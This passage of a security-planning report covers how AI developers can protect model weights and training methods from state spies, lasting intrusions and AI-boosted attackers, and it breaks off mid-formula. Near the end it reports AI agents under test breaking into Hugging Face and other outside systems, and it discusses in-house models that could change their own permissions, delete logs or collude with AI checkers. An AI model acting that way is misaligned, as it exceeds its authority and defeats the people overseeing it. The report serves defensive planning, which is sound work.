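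Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the people with such access secretly work for another state, roughly the rate of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each person is equally and independently likely to be a spy, the chance of at least one is over 99% among 1,000 people, 63% among 200 and 39% among 100. The 0.5% is a guess, but if it is close, a developer would have to cut access drastically to keep spies out altogether.

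Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five protection levels for insights, matched to the same attackers as the levels for weights. At each level, they assume the weights are also suitably protected, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

- Levels 1 and 2 are basic security and normal industry practice.
- Level 3 adds formal classification of data, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers.
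- Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated work areas shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

The RAND study is better evidence of how exposed labs are to attack than of how much damage an attack would do. Its ratings come from 20 specialists who answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and RAND combined their answers into a five-point scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the harm from stealing any particular insight or say which insights deserve protection. But they think frontier developers can probably start on the first three levels now, whatever threat those developers expect.

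### How fast stolen assets lose value

Stolen weights lose value quickly when the model is not yet dangerous. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, matching a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $71 million after one year and $25 million after two. The effective computing power of the newest models would also grow about fifteenfold each year. MiniMax behaved as though a model's age mattered a great deal. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

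Open-weight models, which anyone can download, further shorten the advantage gained by stealing a model. Dean put the American lead over Chinese developers at around six months in 2025, and he treated the leading Chinese models as open. On those figures, a stolen American model would stay ahead of the downloadable ones for about half a year. That is little gain for an OC5 operation, unless the thief also wants the methods that the weights reveal.

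Neither argument applies to a model that is already dangerous. A model that can guide a team through making a novel biological weapon can still do so after three better models have come out. The developer has to protect that model from the day it exists and keep protecting it after withdrawing it from sale. An open-weight model with the same dangerous ability would remove most of the reason to guard the developer's model, but a planner cannot count on that and should not hope for it.

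Insights lose value when a better method replaces them or when someone else finds them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some keep their advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they give no average, so a developer has to estimate this for each important method. It can ask whether the method works across different models and whether outsiders could infer it from a finished model's behaviour. Competitors noticed the idea of a reasoning model as soon as one was on sale, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

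Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who stole the technique before its inventors published it would have had an advantage in every later generation of their own language models.

A thief normally needs chips and engineers to use a stolen method, but open-weight models reduce that need for some methods. Post-training techniques, which are applied after the main training run, are often inexpensive, and a small team can use them on a model it has downloaded. The spread of open models can therefore make a stolen post-training method more valuable, even though it makes stolen weights less valuable.

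Protecting a method early only helps if any competitors who know it protect it too. If three developers know the same trick, a thief will go to the least careful of them. Something similar may have happened with distillation. Anonymous sources said Anthropic's tighter controls had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI. Early protection is most worthwhile for methods that only one developer has and that will stay useful for a long time.

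### A need date for each asset

A developer can build these differences into its schedule by giving each asset its own need date. The start-date rule then needs one more term, x, for the time a stolen copy stays useful. With T as the capability's arrival date, as before, the latest start is the last date s for which

P(T < s + L + x) ≤ r

In effect, the developer adds the useful life of the stolen asset to the lead time. The useful lives below are working assumptions, which each developer should replace with its own estimates.

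| Asset | Useful life of a copy stolen before T | When state-level protection must work |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of models that are not yet dangerous | Months | No date of their own; SL3 will usually do |
| Weights of the first dangerous model | None, since it does not exist before T | At T, and for as long as the model stays dangerous |
| Post-training methods | Weeks to a year | Up to a year before T |
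| Architectures and training recipes that competitors lack | Two years or more | Two years or more before T |
| Chip and data centre designs | As long as the hardware is in use | Possibly several years before T |
| Plans of the future high-security site | As long as the site is in use | Before the designers start to write them |

The last row covers information that has little value today but would help an attacker get into the finished site. The table omits model outputs because competitors are already copying them and the defences are ordinary commercial ones.

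The useful life of a stolen copy, x, matters most for quick measures. Suppose work starts in January 2027, and use Lifland's median of mid-2030 with a constant yearly chance of arrival. A six-month measure has a 9% chance of being late if a stolen copy has no useful life. If the measure protects a training method that stays useful for two years, the chance is 39%. For a three-year project, the same two years raise the chance from 45% to 63%. A developer that delays protecting its methods because the work would take only a few months is therefore overlooking most of the risk.

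These percentages somewhat overstate the harm, because a method stolen two years before T may have lost most of its value by T. Applying the strictest rules to everything the developer's researchers know would also slow them down badly. A reasonable compromise is to bring all sensitive methods up to level 3 now and to start level 4 restrictions on the few methods that competitors do not have and are unlikely to find within two years.

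## Intrusions that later upgrades cannot undo

The start-date rule treats a developer as safe from the day its new protection works, which is true only if no attacker is still inside on that day. Persistent compromise is an intruder's hidden access, or an insider's cooperation, that survives later security upgrades. Suppose an intruder gets in during 2027 and keeps that access. The developer could finish its SL5 project in 2031, two years before the dangerous capability arrives, and still have its first dangerous model stolen.

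### What an upgrade leaves in place

Most upgrades make it harder to get in. Whether they also remove someone who is already inside depends on how that person keeps access.

Firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and server main boards, runs beneath the operating system. A patch closes the flaw that let the intruder in, and reinstalling the operating system deletes malicious programs from the disk, but neither replaces altered firmware. Changed settings can survive too. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by agencies from 13 countries, describes hackers who added their own addresses to routers' lists of permitted connections and their own keys to remote login services. A patched router still accepts both. No software update can repair an altered chip, so the developer has to find the device and replace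 it.

Tighter controls often leave suppliers' access in place because it is legitimate. In the SolarWinds case, hackers added malicious code to several versions of Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks, and customers installed those versions themselves. Removing a compromised version doesn't remove anything else the hackers set up while they had access. Even a ban can leave equipment behind. Three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States years after regulators tried to remove them, according to a congressional investigation described in SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns*.

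An intruder who copies a cryptographic key may be able to log in as a legitimate user. RAND cites an attack on Microsoft's Outlook in which hackers used a stolen key to forge login tokens and reach the accounts of dozens of organisations. Replacing every key stops this, but a single forgotten key can let the intruder back in. New keys also don't protect data that an eavesdropper recorded earlier and can decrypt with the old ones.

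An employee recruited by an attacker is harder to deal with. An upgrade can limit what the employee can reach, and supervised access makes stealing riskier, but the employee still has a real job and a valid pass. If that job is running the servers at the new site, the upgrade may even bring the employee closer to the weights.

A security upgrade cannot take back methods, weights or building plans that an attacker has already copied. At best, the developer can make the copies less useful, for example by redesigning a site whose plans have leaked.

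### How long state intruders have stayed

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that broke into American energy, water, transport and communications networks. In February 2024 the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency and its partners reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years (CISA, 2024). The group used valid accounts and tools already present in those networks, which left little malicious software to find. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's campaign only from mid-2021, which is later than the oldest access the agencies reported.

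Volt Typhoon kept operating after it was exposed. It had begun building a new relay network before an older one was taken down in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen found that the group reserved the new network for its most sensitive intrusions, and that it erased or altered logs in several cases. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation that also affected Energy Department facilities, according to unnamed sources. The three years cover the whole operation, and the group may have spent much less time inside any one victim.

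Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, is best known for breaking into telecom companies. US officials have said it targeted nine in 2024 and stole call audio and records, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. The NSA has traced partly overlapping activity back to at least 2021. The hackers mostly got in through publicly known flaws, and as of August 2025 investigators had not seen them use a secret one, so prompt patching would probably have prevented many of the break-ins.

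Removing the hackers was much harder, because they kept several ways in. They often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them. If defenders close one entrance, the hackers learn of the investigation and can hide their remaining access better. The NSA therefore advises defenders, where possible, to find the full extent of an intrusion before removing all of it at once.

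It is still disputed whether the telecom companies managed this. In December 2024 the FBI and CISA had no timeline for full removal, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). That same month AT&T said it had no state hackers in its networks, and Verizon said it had contained the incident, as Total Telecom reported. In June 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell cited experts who thought the hackers might still be active and that a full search would probably mean examining tens of thousands of devices, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands Answers from AT&T and Verizon on Chinese “Salt Typhoon” Hack*. She later told a committee hearing that both companies had refused to document their repairs.

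T-Mobile seems to have fared better because it found the intruders early. Its staff searched for suspicious activity for months before identifying a compromised system in 2024. The security chief and three colleagues then went to the data centre and cut the system's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*.

The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for less time. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* dates the intrusions to at least March 2020 and attributes them to Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA began responding about nine months later, in December. According to its *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), the hackers went further into only a select group of the organisations that had installed the altered Orion software, and they also used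 other ways in. Uninstalling Orion was not enough to solve the problem for organisations in that group.

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told compromised federal agencies to disconnect from the internet, rebuild the systems the hackers had altered, and replace passwords and other secrets throughout the network. It also recommended reloading trusted firmware onto network devices where possible. Afterwards, each agency had to tell its leaders what risk remained. CISA warned that incomplete work would leave a substantial risk of long-term undetected access.

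None of these victims was an AI developer, and the durations come only from intrusions that somebody found. RAND writes that most intrusions by such groups last for years before discovery, but its source is a 2017 study of software flaws, so the claim has less support than it seems to.

### Flaws that stay secret for years

That 2017 study, also by RAND, is more useful for judging whether an intruder can return after removal. It covers zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. After an exploit developer found such a flaw, outsiders took a median of five years to find it too.

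If the chance of discovery is the same every year, a flaw that an attacker knows about when a three-year project starts has a 66% chance of still being secret when the project ends. For a five-year project, the chance is 50%. An attacker who starts with five such flaws, all equally likely to stay secret and independent of each other, has a 97% chance of still having at least one after five years. A flaw is useful only if the new site runs the software that contains it, which is a good reason to run as little software there as possible.

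### What a year of delay adds

Suppose a developer faces a 15% chance each year of an intrusion that would survive its later upgrades. The 15% is purely illustrative, since no measured rate for AI labs is public. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of at least one such intrusion in n years is

1 − 0.85^n

This puts the chance that an intruder is inside at 28% after two years, 39% after three and 56% after five. Finishing a three-year project a year sooner therefore lowers the chance at the end by about 11 percentage points.

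A higher yearly chance of intrusion does not always increase the benefit of finishing sooner. At 5% a year, finishing in two years instead of three lowers the overall chance of an intrusion by less than 5 percentage points. The reduction is largest, at just under 15 points, when the yearly chance is about one third. At 70% it falls to 6 points, because an intruder has almost certainly got in by the end of the second year.

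Better detection can reduce the risk more than finishing the project sooner. If the developer finds and fully removes half of these intrusions soon after they happen, the effective annual rate falls from 15% to 7.5%, and the chance that an intruder is present at the end of three years falls from 39% to 21%. Finishing a year early without better detection would only lower that chance to 28%. A developer can improve its detection within months, but it may not be able to shorten the construction of a data centre by a year at any price.

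### What to do before the secure site exists

Logging should come first, because a developer can't later create records it never kept. Google found Linwei Ding's earlier uploads by searching his past activity. If a developer deletes its logs after a year and an intruder has been inside for three, the record of the break-in is gone. The developer should keep the important logs from now until well after the new site opens.

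The logs must also be stored where an intruder cannot alter them. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* lists central log storage among the urgent steps against Volt Typhoon. At SL4, RAND adds hardware protection for monitoring logs.

The developer also needs an early record of what its systems should look like. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent comparisons with a reference configuration. If the developer records that configuration after a break-in, it may treat the intruder's changes as normal. For firmware, the developer can compare each device with values the manufacturer publishes, but this helps only if the manufacturer is trustworthy.

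The developer has to check suppliers before ordering equipment for the new site. In September 2024 a Chinese state-sponsored group broke into an American maker of security devices, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. An attacker inside such a company might be able to alter a product before the customer receives it. The developer should ask how each supplier protects its factories and software, and the contract should give the developer the right to inspect them.

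The order of this work matters because a long upgrade programme gives an intruder years of warning. An intruder who reads in an administrator's mail that the developer will replace its login system next spring has reason to set up another way in before then. The developer should therefore search its network thoroughly before it announces major changes, and plan both the search and the new site on accounts and devices separate from the office network.

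Most of these measures are already part of SL3. A developer that intends to reach SL4 or SL5 will have to pay for them anyway, so starting early mainly means paying sooner.

### Building clean and checking what crosses

A developer could bring its existing data centre up to SL5 one system at a time, but it would then have to find every altered device and every stolen key. It's safer to build the secure environment from new equipment with a known history and not migrate old systems into it. The old site can also keep serving customers during construction, whereas disconnecting it from the internet to clean it, as CISA told agencies to do, would stop the service.

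The new environment needs more than a separate location. In its guidance on SolarWinds, CISA counted machines as part of the affected network if they shared account credentials or a trust relationship with the affected software. By that standard, computers in a new building are still part of the old network if staff log in to them with their old accounts. The new site needs its own accounts, cryptographic keys generated inside it, and computers that administrators use only to manage it.

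The developer will still have to bring in some things from the old environment or from outside suppliers, and should check each one as it enters the new environment.

| What crosses | What could come with it | Check at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A recruited insider | Vet each person again for the new post, and admit fewer people |
| The developer's own code | A backdoor planted in the old environment | Review the code, then compile it inside with clean tools |
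| Outside software | Malicious code from a supplier | Bring in only what the site needs, and examine it first |
| Weights and training data | Malicious code in the files, or behaviour planted during training | Convert the files to formats that cannot run code, and retest or retrain the model |
| New equipment | Altered chips or firmware | Inspect it, and compare the firmware with trusted values |

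The number of staff admitted matters as much as the vetting. Suppose 50 people move to the new site and 0.5% of candidates are spies, which is the guess Dean used for people with broad access to a developer's insights. The chance of admitting at least one spy is 22%. Vetting that catches half of the spies lowers it to 12%. If the developer also admits only 25 people, it falls to about 6%.

The checks have to continue after the move, because even an isolated site receives updates and data. RAND cites a count of 17 malware families, all suspected to be the work of states, that reached isolated networks through USB devices over 15 years. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated had unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year.

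A clean rebuild can be better than a faster upgrade of the old site. Suppose that one third of the illustrative 15%, or 5% a year, comes from recruited staff and the rest from compromised machines and keys. If the rebuild removes every intruder who relies on machines or keys but no insiders, the chance of persistent access when the new site opens is 14% after three years and 23% after five. Upgrading the old site without removing anyone would leave a 28% chance after only two years. This comparison is biased towards the rebuild because it assumes perfect checks on machines and code, and ignores what an attacker could steal during the three extra years that a five-year rebuild takes.

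### If an intruder is probably inside already

Finishing a security upgrade early is still useful, though less so, if a state may already be inside the AI company's network. A sceptic could argue that a company with leaky SL3 defences has probably had a state inside for some time, so spending on security now is a waste. Suppose there is already a 50% chance of a lasting intrusion, and a 15% chance of a new one each year until the upgrade is finished. If the upgrade removes no intruders, the chance that one remains at the end is 69% if the work takes three years and 64% if it takes two. Finishing a year early lowers the chance by 5 percentage points, compared with 11 if the network had been free of intruders at the start.

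An intruder inside the company also may not have reached the most important assets. Someone who can read an engineer's email still has to get to the servers that hold the weights and then move terabytes out unnoticed. Limits on data transfers and tighter access to those servers help even while the intruder remains.

The first dangerous model may not exist yet, in which case no intruder has copied it. If the developer trains that model in a clean environment and keeps intruders out, earlier break-ins will not give anyone its weights. A clean rebuild can therefore restore control of the machines and protect whatever the developer creates there, including newer methods, but it cannot recover weights and methods that a thief already has.

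The sceptic is right that expensive new defences around an old network are poor value if an intruder already has several ways through them. A developer that suspects an intruder should first pay for a thorough search and quick limits on access to the weights, then spend its large construction budget on the new environment.

A search that finds nothing should reassure the developer only a little. Suppose the chance of an intruder is 50% before the search, and the search would find 60% of intruders. If it finds none, the chance falls to 29%, which is still too high to justify moving the old machines into the new site.

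## Planning against attackers whose tools keep improving

A secure site designed in January 2027 and opened in January 2030 has to withstand the attackers of 2030 and of every later year it is in use. Anyone who builds defences has this problem, but it is worse now because AI improves attackers' tools every few months, while construction still takes years.

RAND's security levels reflect experts' 2024 judgments of what each class of attacker could feasibly do. This is easy to miss because the levels sound like fixed amounts of protection. Suppose the experts judged an attack feasible for OC4 attackers but not for the criminals in OC3, so the defence against it belongs to SL4. If AI later enables those criminals to carry out the attack, a site that still follows the 2024 SL3 list will no longer stop them.

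AI helps with some parts of an attack much more than others. A model that finds flaws and writes the code to exploit them replaces skilled people and saves time. It doesn't supply legal cover, a cooperative telephone company or an employee inside a chip factory. By 2030 a criminal gang might be as good at attacking software as an intelligence agency is today, but still have no way to alter a router before delivery. The software measures at SL3 will therefore probably go out of date sooner than the physical ones.

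Criminals can't easily use the newest commercial models for hacking, because the models refuse many requests and their developers watch for abuse. Open-weight models remove those obstacles a few months later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions that open models may not match the larger jumps that closed models have made since February. But even a ten-month lag would help little with a security project that takes three years.

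### How fast the tools are improving

AISI also measures models' time horizons for hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it can complete 80% of the time. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

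In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

With a doubling time of d months, task length grows over n months by a factor of

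2^(n/d)

Over a 36-month project, the length of tasks a model can complete would grow by a factor of about 23 at the slower rate and about 200 at the faster one. A model that starts at 16 minutes would reach six hours at the slower rate and 54 hours at the faster one. Over five years, the factors are about 180 and 7,000. Leaving any single model out of the February estimate gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even this small range changes the three-year factor from 440 to 150.

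These numbers are too uncertain to write into a building specification. AISI fitted the curve to a small number of models and does not offer it as a forecast. Its test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can complete. METR's separate tests of software tasks give a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months, which makes the estimated speed of improvement more credible but does not show how long it will last.

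### Attacks on whole networks

A real attack links many such tasks together, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

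By May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. A developer that reviews its defences only when a company announces a new model would have missed this improvement.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

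Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated protection on its machines. AISI had not built in a route through it, so the models had to find their own. The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both are well within the $1,000 budget of an amateur attacker (OC1) on RAND's scale.

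However, an amateur could not have repeated the result against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a human helper might well have improved them.

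These models do better with more computing power, so an attacker's budget matters. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on AISI's first two ranges. Each time computing power grew by the same factor, performance rose by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A state can spend thousands of times more on an attack than AISI spends on a test run, so it may get more out of the same model.

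### Why task length is not the power to breach a hardened site

A model that handles tasks 200 times as long isn't 200 times as likely to break into a well-defended data centre. The exercises used to measure task length all have solutions, but a real site may be impossible to break into with software alone. If the weights are on a network with no outside connection, an attacker needs a person or a device to cross the gap, however good their model is.

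Defenders can also limit how many times an attacker can try each task. Suppose an attack requires ten tasks in a row, and each attempt at a task has an independent 80% chance of success. With one attempt per task, the attack succeeds 11% of the time. Two attempts per task raise that to 66%, and three raise it to 92%. On a test range where alarms have no consequences, a model can keep trying until its token budget runs out. On a closely watched network, the first failure may lead someone to disconnect the machine. Good monitoring therefore reduces the attacker's chances even if it misses some attempts.

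There is less evidence on whether models are getting better at avoiding detection, which matters a great deal here. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that average success in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while success in evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also found that Astra could not compromise fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because that network had strong settings but no defenders.

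Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar distinction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said Zero Energy did not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result gives a developer at roughly SL3 a reason to improve its current network now. It is weaker evidence about a future SL5 site, which would be isolated and guarded.

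### Attackers already use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do much of the work in an espionage campaign. This is Anthropic's own account, but it is an early sign that states also use AI to save skilled labour. An intelligence agency that needs fewer people for each operation can run more operations, so a developer too minor to target in 2027 may be worth an OC4 operation by 2030.

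So far AI seems to have made familiar attacks easier without adding new kinds. In the real attacks where the NCSC saw AI used, it did not enable a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote access services. It also notes that the NCSC's review covers the year to the end of August 2026. That period ends just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the next review will be more informative.

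### The developer's own models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. No outside attacker was directing them. OpenAI has said that Astra, its strongest model, was not involved. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude have also broken into outside systems.

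A developer should therefore include its own models among the attackers it plans for. These models may be more capable than any an outsider has, since a company uses its newest model internally before releasing it. They also work inside the network, often with permission to read code and run programs. Some have no safeguards because researchers need such versions for their tests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies keep an inventory of every model in internal use and automatically check which ones need a full risk assessment. It warns that if another AI does the checking, it might collude with the model being checked.

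The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* classes a misaligned or compromised model as an insider threat. Its first revision has no measures specifically for that threat, though many of its defences against states would help. For instance, the standard places AI-led experiments in confined environments, away from the networks that hold the most sensitive weights. If a model helps to administer the site, the developer should also prevent it from changing its own permissions, deleting its logs or loosening the limits on outgoing data.

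After the summer's incidents, the NCSC warned that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough. This is especially true of model weights at a secure site, because a copy cannot be recalled once it has left the building.

### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. ITPro reports that two British government pilot schemes have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of its own research platform for flaws. Among other problems, it found and fixed a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

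The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products with AI and published 26 advisory entries covering 75 issues. It normally publishes fewer than five entries a month, according to CyberScoop. The figures come from the company itself, which was a launch partner in Anthropic's programme to give defenders early access to Mythos. They also reflect how many flaws its products already had.

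AI developers are well placed to benefit because they have the strongest models first. A developer can search its own code for flaws with a new model months before outsiders can use it, and even longer before an open-weight equivalent appears. Searching should also get cheaper, since looking for flaws in one's own network is much the same work as attacking someone else's. Attacking Zero Energy cost 61% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra.

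AI could also shorten the time an attacker's zero-days stay secret. If the median time to rediscovery is five years, as RAND found, a zero-day known to an attacker at the start of a three-year project has a 66% chance of still being secret at the end. If AI cut the median to one year, the chance would fall to about 13%. Attackers would use AI to find replacements, though. A site that runs very little software benefits most, because the developer can search all of it thoroughly before an attacker does.

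Waiting can therefore make some of the work cheaper. A developer that plans to open a site in 2030 gains little from paying experts to review its code in 2027, because the code will change and the tools of 2029 will be better. The site is empty until it opens, so nobody can exploit the flaws in the meantime. This does not apply to the network the developer uses today, because attackers can exploit its flaws now.

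Construction and vetting don't get cheaper in the same way. AI cannot make concrete set faster or get a government to create a new clearance procedure. It may help engineers design secure chips, but a manufacturer still has to make them, and the *SL5 Standard* says a customer cannot influence the manufacturer's plans after the fact. A developer can therefore postpone much of the software work for the new site, but should not postpone the hardware and buildings in the hope that AI will make them cheaper.

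### Specify for the completion date

The specification should describe the attackers the developer expects when the site opens and for some years afterwards. "SL4" alone is too vague, because RAND based the level on what attackers could do in 2024. A project that will finish in 2030 could instead assume the following:

- criminal groups have the software skills of today's state-sponsored groups, but not their insiders or their access to suppliers;
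- any widely used program at the site contains a flaw that some attacker can find and exploit within hours;
- at least one AI model inside the site is more capable than any available outside and may act against instructions.

The second assumption is already close to the truth. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a way to exploit it at ten hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours. An isolated site can hardly do that, because someone has to examine every update before bringing it in. Its designers should therefore assume it will often run software with known flaws, and arrange it so that an attacker can't get the weights by exploiting a single flaw.

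### Prefer limits that skill cannot overcome

Better tools help an attacker get past a software check, but they don't make a slow cable carry more data. The *SL5 Standard* therefore relies on hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the networks that hold the weights. The cap works even if the attacker has complete control of the servers and nobody has noticed.

The Zero Energy range shows how limits that depend on settings can fail. AISI built it with a specialist security company, and the NCSC helped review its design, but a mistake in one router's settings still opened a way around its defences. A developer that relies on settings to keep its model weights in is counting on nobody making a similar mistake for years.

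The cap has to be low enough to slow the theft of the smallest copy a thief could use. Two terabytes of weights, the amount Dean uses, would take 185 days to leave at one megabit per second. If the thief first shrank the file to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, it would take 46 days. Dean also expects better methods to make frontier models smaller later in his scenario, so a cap that is safe in 2027 may be too high in 2030. The hardware should let the developer lower the cap easily, but let only people physically at the site raise it.

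A low cap on outgoing data also restricts legitimate work. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for about 600 copies of a model each producing 50 tokens a second. A developer with many thousands of AI agents would have to keep most of the agents' work inside. The standard suggests removing the models' reasoning from answers before sending them out, or sending only summaries. It also requires larger transfers to be made on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

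If the weights are not much larger than the data the site has to send out, the cap fails and the developer needs another control. The cap also gives almost no protection to algorithmic insights, because they are so small.

### Leave room to upgrade

Some parts of the design have to be settled years before others. The table lists a suggested time to settle each part, based on how much an attacker gains against it from better tools.

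| Part of the site | How much better attack tools matter | When to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, shielding and separate networks | Little | At the start, with spare space and power |
| Cap on outgoing data | Little, unless the weights shrink | Hardware at the start, the limit itself before opening |
| Security features of accelerators | Moderately, because firmware can have flaws | With the manufacturer at the start, with firmware that can be replaced |
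| Encryption between buildings | Moderately | Space and cabling at the start, devices late |
| Software inside the site | A great deal | A short list at the start, versions and code review just before opening |
| Monitoring | A great deal, for both sides | Sensors and log storage at the start, analysis tools last |

The *SL5 Standard* requires encryption between buildings to use two devices in a row from different suppliers. An attacker who breaks one still faces the other, and the developer can replace the broken one without redesigning the connection. Using two identical devices would be simpler, but they would share the same flaws.

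### Set review dates in advance

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by about 40% in one quarter, so a developer that kept its November 2025 plans unchanged would have badly underestimated its attackers. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows about 2.4-fold in six months and nearly sixfold in a year. Reviewing plans every six months is a reasonable minimum, with an extra review after a surprise such as Zero Energy.

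At each review, the developer should run its own tests as well as read other people's results. It can build a simulated copy of the planned site, disconnected from everything else, and let its strongest model attack the copy with the model's safeguards off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of AISI's range will test attacks starting both outside and inside the network. The developer should do the same, because starting outside tests the barriers, while starting inside tests what a recruited employee or a misbehaving model could reach.

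If every review restarts the building's design, the site will never open. The developer should decide at the start which parts a review can change freely, such as the software list, the data limit and the monitoring. It should allow changes to the building only if a test shows that an attacker could get the weights out despite all of those controls.

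## What it costs to build too early

Early attackers, lasting intrusions and improving attack tools are reasons to start sooner, but a developer that does so may finish its secure site years before any of its models needs one. It will have spent money it could have used elsewhere, its equipment will age in the meantime, and its design may turn out to be wrong. If researchers also have to work under the new restrictions, the developer gets less research for its money and may lose some of its staff.

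### Money tied up

There are only rough guesses of what SL5 would cost. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, puts full-scale secure facilities at tens of billions of dollars. The essay shows no calculation and doesn't specify how many sites the money would buy or whether it covers the chips.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or AI division. He gave this figure in a February 2024 talk, written up as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He said it was not a well-calibrated estimate, and he did not say for how many years the company would pay it. Over five years, a third of a $3 billion annual budget is $5 billion, and a third of a $12 billion annual budget is $20 billion. Walls and guards don't cost more because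 a company has grown, so the share may be smaller for today's larger developers.

Neither guess is the cost of building early. A frontier developer needs data centres anyway, so only the extra cost of the security counts, and only for the years in which nobody needs it yet. If that extra cost is K, the money could have earned a yearly return i, and the site is ready e years too soon, the developer loses

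K × ((1 + i)^e − 1)

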